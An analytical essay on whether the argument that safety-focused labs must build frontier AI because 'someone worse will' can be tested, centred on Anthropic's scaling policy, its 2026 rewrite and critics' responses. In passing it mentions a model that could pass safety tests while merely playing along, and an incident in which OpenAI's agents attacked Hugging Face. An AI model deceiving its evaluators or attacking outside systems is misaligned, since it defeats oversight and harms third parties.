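# "If we don't, someone worse will": can the case for safety-focused labs building frontier AI be tested?

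## The argument, and what it means to say it cannot be tested

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems also warn that such systems could do catastrophic harm. They often justify building them by arguing that if a careful company stayed out, less careful ones would build the same technology anyway, and the world would be no safer. This is a replaceability argument, the claim that an act is justified because, if the agent refrained, someone else would do it with an equal or worse result. People have long defended arms sales in the same way.

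Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A safety-focused lab is a company that gives reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason for building it. The clearest example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sets out its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company held that serious safety research needs large models, so too much caution would mean the most safety-conscious researchers "only ever engage with systems that are far behind the frontier". It added that safety research must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, and called balancing these concerns a difficult trade-off. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, gives a shorter version of the argument. In it, Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet and says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless",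 it would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever abstains.
2. Developers differ in how much care they take.
3. A careful developer at the frontier improves the outcome.
4. The improvement outweighs any speeding of the race.

In 2023, Anthropic argued for expecting powerful AI because the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, models had kept improving predictably as they grew, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. These facts make further progress likely as long as somebody pays for it, but whether somebody always would is a separate question. The premise can be read modestly, as saying that if any single company stopped, the others would carry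 on, or strongly, as saying that nothing companies and governments could realistically do together would prevent the technology's arrival.

A company deciding whether to build needs only the modest reading, that its own withdrawal would change little. Critics mostly attack the strong one. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what the market rewards. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that computer chips offer a point of intervention, because nobody could keep up anything like the present pace without enormous stocks of them and the energy to run them. Both could be right and the modest reading could still hold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combines the two readings in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026)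 when he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asks him to separate them and say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it.

Anthropic is not alone in accepting the first premise. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compared essays that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published in the autumn of 2024, and found that both presented artificial general intelligence as historically inevitable and their own firms as indispensable to its going well. Two essays are a small sample, and OpenAI also claims to care about safety. Elon Musk's company xAI does not make safety its main reason for existing, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* paraphrases him as saying that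 research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Governments reason similarly. President Trump turned down a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Krueger listed "If we don't do it, somebody else will" among the industry's general motives, alongside the desire for money.

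Every competitor can say that if it doesn't build frontier AI, someone worse will, so the premise cannot show which of them ought to be building. It is also partly self-fulfilling, since each company's work becomes evidence that the next one cites. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would do better if all held back. This makes the premise harder to test, because the fact that rivals are building does not show that they would have built as fast if the careful company had stayed out.

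The claim that developers differ in care is easier to examine. Amodei says they differ in what safeguards they put in place and how they test them, how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Outsiders can check some of this. But the less careful party changes from one statement to the next. In the constitution it is other developers, while Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* says that not building either deprives humanity of benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Comparing a lab with a competitor requires quite different evidence from comparing it with a foreign government. The essay also concedes that Anthropic had less severe incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers may still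 differ, but by less than the simplest version of the argument suggests.

Anthropic gives two main ways a careful developer could improve matters. The first is access to frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers who want to study or retrain a model's inner workings need more access than a customer gets. The second is influence, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practices because staff and customers reward those practices. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which Anthropic practice had won them over, and that those companies then became more interested in it "almost without fail". Amodei is an interested party and gives no names or figures, but his account begins to answer an earlier complaint by Matuschak. *Anthropic*,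 Matuschak's set of notes on the 2023 essay, objected that the company had not discussed how its actions would affect other labs.

A safety-focused lab can also make it more acceptable for others to build AI. Liron Shapira, a commentator quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), said of Anthropic that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Amodei allows that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. By his account, then, a lab could move more slowly and still achieve some of the benefit.

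The fourth premise is a sum that nobody has been able to do. When a dealer declines to sell a rifle, another dealer's sale takes the place of his. AI differs, because the rivals' models appear whether or not the careful company trains one, and its own model comes on top of theirs. Let B stand for the risk that the careful company removes from what others do, O for the risk from its own systems, and S for the risk it adds by speeding everyone up. Its presence makes the world safer only if

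B > O + S.

The quantity O + S − B is the company's marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what others would create anyway. According to the replaceability argument, this number is negative for a sufficiently careful developer. Amodei grants that S is above zero, since being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks S is large, because Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too. He also thinks B is too small, because he considers the safety standard that Anthropic sets for others to match still far too low. Amodei replies in effect that the company's track record validates the strategy. But the record covers only a world with Anthropic in it, and the claim is about how that world compares with one where Anthropic never existed.

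### Falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He contrasted Einstein's general relativity with the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. General relativity predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by a definite amount, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that it did not. Adler's theory could explain why one man would push a child into the water to drown it, and equally why another would give his life trying to save the child. Adler's followers saw this as a strength, but Popper thought it was the theory's great weakness, because nothing a person did could count against it. He did not conclude that unfalsifiable statements are false or meaningless, and they may well be true, but observation cannot correct them if they are wrong.

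The claim that someone will build powerful AI has no limit of time or place, so no amount of waiting can refute it. Popper singled out existence claims of this form. A version that can be wrong names a company and a date, such as "if this company had not released this model, that company would have released one as capable, with weaker safeguards, within six months." The evidence for or against this version has to be indirect because it concerns events that did not happen. The best evidence comes from cases where a company did hold back and others could observe what its rivals did next.

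Claims about whether a careful developer is making AI safer meet a further obstacle, which Anthropic described itself. Its 2023 essay sorted the possible futures by how hard safety turns out to be, from optimistic scenarios in which existing techniques nearly suffice to pessimistic ones in which the problem has no solution. It warned that the most pessimistic might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that behaves well on even very hard tests could be safe, or could be playing along. Anthropic hoped that interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals what it is doing, would one day tell these apart. Without some such method, good test results fit both the hypothesis that the strategy is working and the hypothesis that it is failing badly. (Defenders can also blame a failed prediction on a supporting assumption and keep the central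 claim, as they can in any science.)

### When a justification constrains anyone

A justification that rests on an untestable claim about the world has a different fault from one that permits every act. A Quaker may refuse to bear arms because he believes there is something of God in every person. No experiment can test that belief, but it rules out enlisting, and his neighbours can see whether he has enlisted. A company may predict that a rival will match its new model within six months, which anyone can check when the six months are up. But if the company would have released the model whatever it expected of the rival, the prediction ruled nothing out. Critics who call the replaceability argument unfalsifiable often mean that it has this second fault, which is more serious for anybody who wants to hold a company to its word.

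The argument needs a test of its own. A justification constrains conduct only if someone names an act in advance, states the circumstances in which it would be wrong, and lets outsiders tell whether those circumstances hold. The act has to be named in advance because a reason chosen afterwards can fit whatever was done. The circumstances have to be stated because a company that promises only to act responsibly can decide each time what responsibility requires. Outsiders have to be able to check because, if only the company can observe a condition, they must rely on its good faith to keep to it.

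Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A sincere commitment like this can still fall short, because he states what the company would do but not what finding would change its beliefs. Mowshowitz objects that he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would discover that building AI safely had failed, and then stop.

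The industry has tried to do better mainly through if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a given capability, given safeguards will be in place or work will be delayed. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers the promise. Anthropic included commitments of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, in September 2023, and rewrote the policy in February 2026. Six months before the first version, the company had announced a plan that contained all three parts of the test in outline. It would develop models beyond a certain threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and it would let an independent organisation evaluate both the models' capabilities and their safety.

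### One release that fails and one that passes

The same 2023 essay describes a release decision that fails this test. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it commercially. It said it later began deploying Claude because the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. This is marginal-risk reasoning, which holds that a release adds less risk when competing products are closer to the model. The restraint was real, and the reason for deploying may have been good. But the essay doesn't specify how large a gap would have made release wrong, and it explains the decision only after deployment had begun. Outsiders could not have measured the gap in 2022 anyway, because they did not have the model.

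Anthropic could have made the same decision pass, but it would have had to say in 2022 that it would hold Claude back until a public model came within a stated margin of it on named tests, and then let an outside body run them. News that an unreleased model was far ahead might have spurred competitors on, and Anthropic says it tries to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it publishes nothing about how they work. A company can therefore have honest safety reasons for failing the third part of the test.

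Suppose a developer announces in January that it will not release its next model if a named laboratory finds that the model lets non-specialists complete more than a stated share of the steps in making a dangerous pathogen. In May the laboratory publishes a result under the limit, and in June the developer releases the model. The decision to release can be tested because everyone knew beforehand which result would have made it wrong, and everyone can read the result. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a similar law. Qualified third parties would test models above a set amount of computing power for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons, and the government could block a release that presented "unacceptable risks". Someone would still have to define "unacceptable" before the results came in.

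The nearest real case is a limit on how Anthropic uses its own models internally. In November 2026 the company committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei said the delay could grow over time. The commitment specifies what Anthropic will not do and for how long, but much depends on who decides whether a model advances the frontier. Anthropic had invited outside evaluators to work inside the company that autumn to verify its safety commitments, and they could in principle check whether it follows the rule. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access the labs promised.

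The rule therefore comes close to passing, but passing shows only that a constraint exists, and the constraint may be very weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, pictures a car doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop, and he estimates that the 14-day wait slows the car to 85.

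## The case for building at the frontier and keeping commitments flexible

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its RSP and dropped the promise that had set it apart, which was to pause training and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under the new version, Anthropic publishes safety goals and regular risk assessments, and decides for itself whether to continue. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended the change in detail, speaking for himself and not for the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended it more briefly to TIME.

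Karnofsky helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023. He had pressed for this change for about a year because he thought flaws in the old design were already distorting Anthropic's safety work. He did not believe that the models of early 2026 posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he had long known that regulation was lacking. He concedes that Anthropic let people think the old promise was more binding than it was.

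### Pausing alone

Kaplan's reason was that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* quotes him. He saw no sense in making one-sided promises while competitors were "blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a fuller version of this argument from the policy. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

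Karnofsky rejects the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see another company's pause as an opportunity, and that a promise to stop would get no concessions from them. He declines to name these companies, so outsiders cannot check the claim against their conduct. He also says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative, but he opposes a promise to pause that would hold even without that alternative.

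A lone pause might still do good, because governments might take notice if a company with billions at stake stopped because it feared its own product. Karnofsky grants that this could happen one day, but he expected that in the political climate of early 2026 a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks that a company in the lead is the most credible advocate of a general slowdown.

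Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would reverse the order. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland therefore accepts a form of the replaceability argument as a last resort. He disagrees with Anthropic about whether to stop first to find out what the rival will do, and about how much time safety needs. He thinks it needs many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China would cover.

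Defenders of building at the frontier accept that a company may sometimes give up some of its advantage. In October 2026, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but kept them from general release until June, when stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks were ready. Amodei estimated that the delay probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. He also said that the race to the top works only for a company at the frontier. On this view, a lead is worth having partly because a company can give up some of it for safety.

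Anthropic went further in November. It paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no particular danger had prompted the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that he considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. A six-week delay is much shorter than the open-ended halt Kaplan had in mind, but it shows that the company came to think some slowing down on its own was worthwhile.

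### Promises made in ignorance

Karnofsky's second argument would matter even to a company with no close rivals. A firm promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it has predicted the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it hasn't. When Anthropic wrote the first RSP in 2023, language models were little more than chat programs, and the company was trying to specify the safeguards that much more capable systems would need.

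Karnofsky's main example was security. People generally read the higher levels of the old policy as requiring Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from state-backed thieves. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security by then without a pause that might last years, or restrictions that amounted to one. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged the highest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need the help of national security agencies.

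Even the achievable parts of the old policy had mixed results. Karnofsky thinks the focus on preventing theft of model weights drew effort towards a few impressive measures and perhaps away from dull, general improvements in security. But he credits the RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into giving help that their safeguards should block), at least for chemical and biological weapons. That took work from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but within reach.

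This argument is persuasive as advice about managing safety work, but on its own it is a weaker case against promising to pause. If a model needs protection from state-backed thieves before it is safe to build, and nobody can provide that protection, that is a reason not to build the model. Karnofsky can resist that conclusion only by adding that others would build one anyway, so his argument again depends on the claim about rivals.

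He does believe a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, and has a private document on what they might be. But he has very little confidence that he could write them down as a reliable rule, because so much would depend on the politics of the moment and on whom the evidence would persuade. He also doesn't favour promises that depend on how careful competitors are, because a company often cannot find out what safeguards they have or how capable their unreleased models are. A company that accepts this reasoning has an honest motive for not stating when going ahead would be wrong, but outsiders then have nothing to hold it to.

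### The grey zone

Anthropic based its 2023 policy on the expectation that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the test results would be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to convince everyone else.

Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk from biological weapons was low. Passing did not show that the risk was high, because making a weapon takes more than knowing biology. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards as a precaution. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk, despite a well-funded randomised trial. Anthropic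 adds that by the time laboratory studies finish, more powerful models are available.

Karnofsky calls the space between these two cases a grey zone and expects companies to spend a long time in it. A company that paused there would be asking others to share a concern it could not justify, and he fears they would conclude it was a false alarm.

In the grey zone, where nobody can show that the risk is low or that it is high, a rule's effect depends on who has the burden of proof. A company that must stop unless it can show that the risk is low will stop, while one that must stop only once someone shows that the risk is high will carry on, perhaps for years and through several generations of models. Anthropic assumed the worst about biological weapons, but the safeguards this required were practical. When the only adequate safeguard is to stop, the uncertainty is just as great, so it can't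 by itself justify shifting the burden of proof to those who say the risk is high. To justify that shift, the defenders again need the premise that a pause would hand the lead to somebody worse.

### A reason not to look

A company also has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would be expensive. Under the old RSP, finding that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to slow down or stop, at great expense and, in Karnofsky's view, with little benefit to the public. He describes heavy pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. His account supports the change he wanted, but it is hardly flattering to his employer, and he was in a position to know.

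In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance institute GovAI, Williams and Freund found a related problem in the old policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They set out three choices. Anthropic could honor its promise to pause and fall behind. It could leave the promise in place and then invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third choice because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow.

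Their agreement is more credible because they came to it reluctantly. Their first reaction was rather negative, and they still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. This worries them less than others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They accept that the collective action problem "is real", but conclude that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

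Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have stayed flexible about pausing while making other firm commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deployed models above a certain capability. Neither would give a competitor the lead. Removing the threshold also doesn't remove the pressure to find that a model is safe, since investors and customers still want the model. Outside review would do more to relieve that pressure, but the new policy requires it only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky replies that few suitable reviewers exist, and that a company would struggle to defend itself in public against an unfair verdict based on its secrets. The GovAI researchers think a firm promise to work with such reviewers would encourage more of them to appear.

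### What the argument would forbid

Putting numbers on the comparison between a world with the careful lab and one without it shows that the answer can go against building. In an online debate about Anthropic, one commenter imagined an employee who puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and at 30% if another company does. The commenter offered these figures only for the sake of argument. Suppose they apply to whichever company gets there first, and that a careful lab that joins the race has a 25% chance of being first. The risk if it joins is then

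0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30% = 26.25%,

plus any risk it adds by making everyone go faster. If the lab stays out, the risk is 30% multiplied by the chance that rivals build AGI anyway. Joining is wrong whenever the first total is larger than the second.

| Chance that rivals build anyway | Risk if the lab abstains | Added risk from a faster race above which joining is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 3.75 points |
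| 95% | 28.5% | 2.25 points |
| 90% | 27% | 0.75 points |
| 87.5% | 26.25% | none |
| 80% | 24% | joining is wrong already |

If joining doesn't speed up the race, it is still wrong when the chance that rivals build anyway is below 87.5%. The careful lab should therefore stay out if it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the technology would never arrive without it, even though it is twice as safe as its competitors. If rivals are certain to build, the lab can add up to 3.75 percentage points of risk before joining becomes wrong, which is the 15-point difference in safety multiplied by its one-in-four chance of being first. A lab with only a 10% chance of being first could add up to 1.5 points.

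By the same arithmetic, a company may have to slow down even if its rivals don't. Suppose the rivals are certain to build, and a delay reduces the careful lab's chance of being first from 25% to 20%. If the lab uses the time to cut its own system's risk from 15% to 10%, the total risk falls from 26.25% to 26%, and the lab should wait. If it can cut its own risk only to 12%, the total rises to 26.4%, and it should carry on. Waiting reduces the total only if the lab gets its own risk below 11.25%. Kaplan's view that stopping would help nobody is therefore a judgement about what a company could do with the time, as well as about its rivals.

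The model is crude, and some of its faults favour joining. It counts only the risk from the first system. If rivals built AGI at the full 30% risk after the careful lab won, and the two risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe after that win would be 40.5%. Joining would then carry a total risk of 32.6%, which is higher than the risk of staying out, even if the lab did not speed up the race. Joining would make sense only if a win by the careful lab cut the risk from later systems to below about 17.6%, perhaps because governments copied its safeguards or because its AI helped to defend against the others.

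Other omissions bias the model against joining. Mowshowitz points out that the race to the top does not depend on beating competitors to AGI, yet the model holds the rivals' risk at 30% whatever the careful lab does. If the careful lab's example lowered that to 28%, the total risk from joining would fall by 1.5 percentage points. Amodei would object to the fixed percentages, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI and any harm short of catastrophe.

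Nobody has measured any of the inputs. The two risk figures come from a hypothetical question, and the 25% is made up. The chance that rivals would build anyway and the risk added by a faster race both concern a world that no one can observe. If rivals are certain to build, a lab may join if it believes it adds three points of risk but not if it believes it adds four, and no existing evidence could show which belief is right.

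## The case that the argument excuses almost anything

If no evidence can settle whether a company should join the race, the company has to rely on its own judgement, and critics expect it to decide to go ahead every time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written five weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Zvi Mowshowitz feared that pointing to worse companies would become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead at almost any level of risk whenever stopping would be expensive.

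The old policy's escape clause applied only when another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz reads the new policy as letting Anthropic cross such a threshold first, unless its rivals have explicitly promised to hold back. If he is right, Anthropic could now justify crossing it by expecting a rival to do something worse, even if none has.

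The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that Anthropic released a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. He went further than Mowshowitz and argued that a company which has decided the race is better if it takes part "can never decide not to race".

"Never" is too strong, since a comparison of the risks of joining and abstaining can favor abstaining. But a weaker version of Lovely's point holds. Suppose researchers discover that advanced AI is twice as dangerous as everyone had thought. The risk that a careful company removes from what others do doubles, but so do the risk from its own systems and the risk it adds by speeding up the race, so the comparison comes out the same. Evidence that the technology is more dangerous may be a good reason to seek a joint pause, but it gives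 a company that accepts the argument no reason to leave on its own. To have such a reason, the company would have to learn something unfavorable about itself, such as that its safeguards are no better than its rivals' or that its releases have led rivals to release their systems sooner.

### What every developer can say

The "someone worse" argument requires only one worse developer, so every company except the least careful can use it, and even that company can point to a foreign government. The fact that every developer can say the others are worse doesn't discredit the argument by itself, because some of them may be right, just as some drivers who claim to be more careful than most are right.

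Jared Kaplan said that if all of Anthropic's competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was committed to doing as well or better. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from that commitment. Mowshowitz took the standard to mean being as responsible as the least responsible major rival, though he expected Anthropic to choose to do much better. A stricter version of the argument would require a company to be safer, by a specified margin, than the developers who would gain if it withdrew. Some companies would fail that test, and outsiders could check at least the part that depends on published safeguards.

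Mowshowitz also thinks the argument does harm each time a company with a reputation for caution uses it, because others become less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He may be right, but the effect would be hard to detect, since companies that never meant to slow down can cite the argument too.

### Costs now and benefits later

Critics also object to the timing. A company that builds frontier AI adds to the danger and speeds up the race now, while the benefits depend largely on whether it is still ahead and still careful when the most dangerous systems appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who never trusted the RSP, says that AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive go back on it "as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he could recall was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for his company, DeepMind, and sold it to Google, which had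 promised an ethics board. Yudkowsky says Google then broke its side of the deal.

Some of the benefits already exist. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's policy with modestly strengthening safeguards, getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write safety frameworks, and putting the idea of such frameworks into laws in California and New York. Anyone can check that these safeguards, frameworks and laws exist, but they are small benefits compared with the one the argument depends on, a lower chance of catastrophe.

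The timing matters most when the promised benefit is restraint. A company that plans to use its lead for safety later can say at every release that the time hasn't come yet. Mowshowitz therefore has more hope for a lab that takes a stand today than for one that says it will later. He gives Anthropic credit for standing up for its beliefs in its dispute with the US Department of War, whether or not its choices there were wise.

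### The 2023 exchange and the market

In 2023, a critic complained on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's first RSP did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what would let it resume. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, pointed to the policy's promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. He called the conditions "very clear" and said the critic seemed not to have read the policy.

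Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, sided with the critic. He saw the security conditions as a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it chose, and couldn't picture a situation where the company wanted to continue but couldn't. Hubinger agreed that the commitment to pause was relatively weak, but he still thought there was a reasonable chance it would cause a pause, and suggested a prediction market.

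Habryka set up a play-money market on whether the security commitments, as they stood that October, would make Anthropic pause scaling up its models for at least a month. He and Hubinger would decide the outcome together, and he named five people to call on in turn if they disagreed. He also said he would resolve the market as No if Anthropic changed the commitments without strengthening them, because the originals would not really have mattered. The market put the chance of a pause at 21% in February 2025 and 11% in October 2025. By April 2026 it was about zero, as Mowshowitz reported, although AI had advanced quickly and Anthropic was arguably in the lead.

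The market is weaker evidence for Habryka than it looks. A commitment can work by getting safeguards built in time, so that no pause is needed, and Anthropic did put stricter safeguards in place in 2025. One commenter on the market raised the opposite problem, that it would count as a Yes even if the company stopped for a month or two, made a token improvement and carried on. Another of Habryka's predictions is better evidence. He says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that protecting models from state-backed hackers was not achievable and that the company would rewrite that requirement before it had to meet it, and that they dismissed this. In February 2026, the company dropped the requirement.

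Hubinger replied that he had been answering the claim that the policy didn't state its conditions clearly, and had never said that Anthropic could not change them. He added that such policies had always depended on becoming law, which now looked extremely unlikely. Habryka compared this to a website operator who assures a worried user that the privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then uses a clause in that policy to rewrite it and shares the messages. He thought the real condition was whether Anthropic's leaders believed a pause was a good idea, which the policy did not mention.

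Hubinger's distinction is sound, and clear conditions did some good because they let everyone see what Anthropic had given up. But a condition stated in advance constrains its author only as far as changing it is difficult or damaging. Habryka overstates his case if he means that Anthropic could revise the policy freely, since Holden Karnofsky needed about a year to get the change through and the company was heavily criticised for it. The next change will probably be easier and less damaging. Habryka thinks Anthropic has now disowned the word "commitment" so thoroughly that nobody could accuse it of breaking one, and Mowshowitz suggests the company say "intending" instead. Another critic, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, observed that people want commitments so that they can rely on them when circumstances are unfavourable.

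Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded part of this. He said that much of the original policy, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and said he was among those who had acted poorly. He also said the early versions contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through", which is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's claim that the conditions for a pause were very clear.

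Thomas nevertheless thinks the new policy is better, though he felt something like grief for the spirit of the first version. Like Karnofsky, he believes the first version's precise thresholds distorted priorities. He wanted critics to ask whether the new policy would have good consequences, and said he could name three significant complaints about it that he expected nobody on X to make. Mowshowitz replied that statements are much harder to criticise usefully when they aren't commitments.

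### Who gains from agreeing

Many of the people best informed about whether Anthropic should keep building would lose money if it stopped. Habryka says senior employees who defended the old policy gained social acceptance for working at the company, and are now worth at least ten million dollars each and often billions. One reader of Karnofsky's defence was astonished that people could write such long replies without mentioning the money, and pointed out that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his wife, stood to become billionaires when Anthropic went public.

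After a stock market listing, outside shareholders would also have something to lose. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thought a listed company that did the same would probably face a strong market reaction. People can gain importance as well as money. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted a passage from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about an executive convinced that he has the best chance, perhaps 80%, of making the technology turn out well. Such a person would feel obliged to build it first.

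These interests are a reason to discount what Anthropic's staff say in favour of the argument, but they do not show that it is false. Some people outside the company accept part of it. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable given Anthropic's aims and that the company was right to abandon it, though he would rather it stopped building bigger models and campaigned for a pause. Williams and Freund also reluctantly came to accept the change.

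Suspicion about motives can also be stretched to fit any decision, much as Adler's theory of inferiority feelings could be stretched to fit any behavior. When Anthropic declines to slow down, critics can point to its revenue. When it called for an industry-wide slowdown in June 2026, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a listing at close to $1 trillion days earlier. If the same financial stake can explain both decisions, neither is evidence about motive. A long and expensive pause that rivals did not share would be much harder to explain by self-interest.

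### Judging one decision at a time

The best reply to the critics is that outsiders can judge a company's actions even when its policy leaves it free to choose. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from its models, every three to six months. If the company goes ahead with a system it considers high-risk, the report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Others could then compare each claim about rivals with what those rivals went on to do. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic's published safety goals are not hard commitments, but the company says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. After several years of these reports, readers could see whether Anthropic's reasoning had ever led it to stop.

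Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the reports but worried about the loss of fixed thresholds. Without them, he said, danger could build up slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Someone who compares each model only with the one before might approve every release and still be alarmed by the total change. Outsiders who judge decisions one by one therefore need a fixed point of comparison, such as the level of risk in Anthropic's first report.

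The critics should be open to correction too. The LessWrong commenter who quoted the book also said that "I told you so" is credible only if the critic links to the original prediction, and noted that Mowshowitz had bet on No in Habryka's market. Yudkowsky asks people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, ignoring promises not yet kept and debatable signs of hope. It is fair to ignore the promises, but he sets no date by which he could be proved wrong.

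Mowshowitz wrote in April 2026 that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period despite significant harm to itself, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about the universal excuse.

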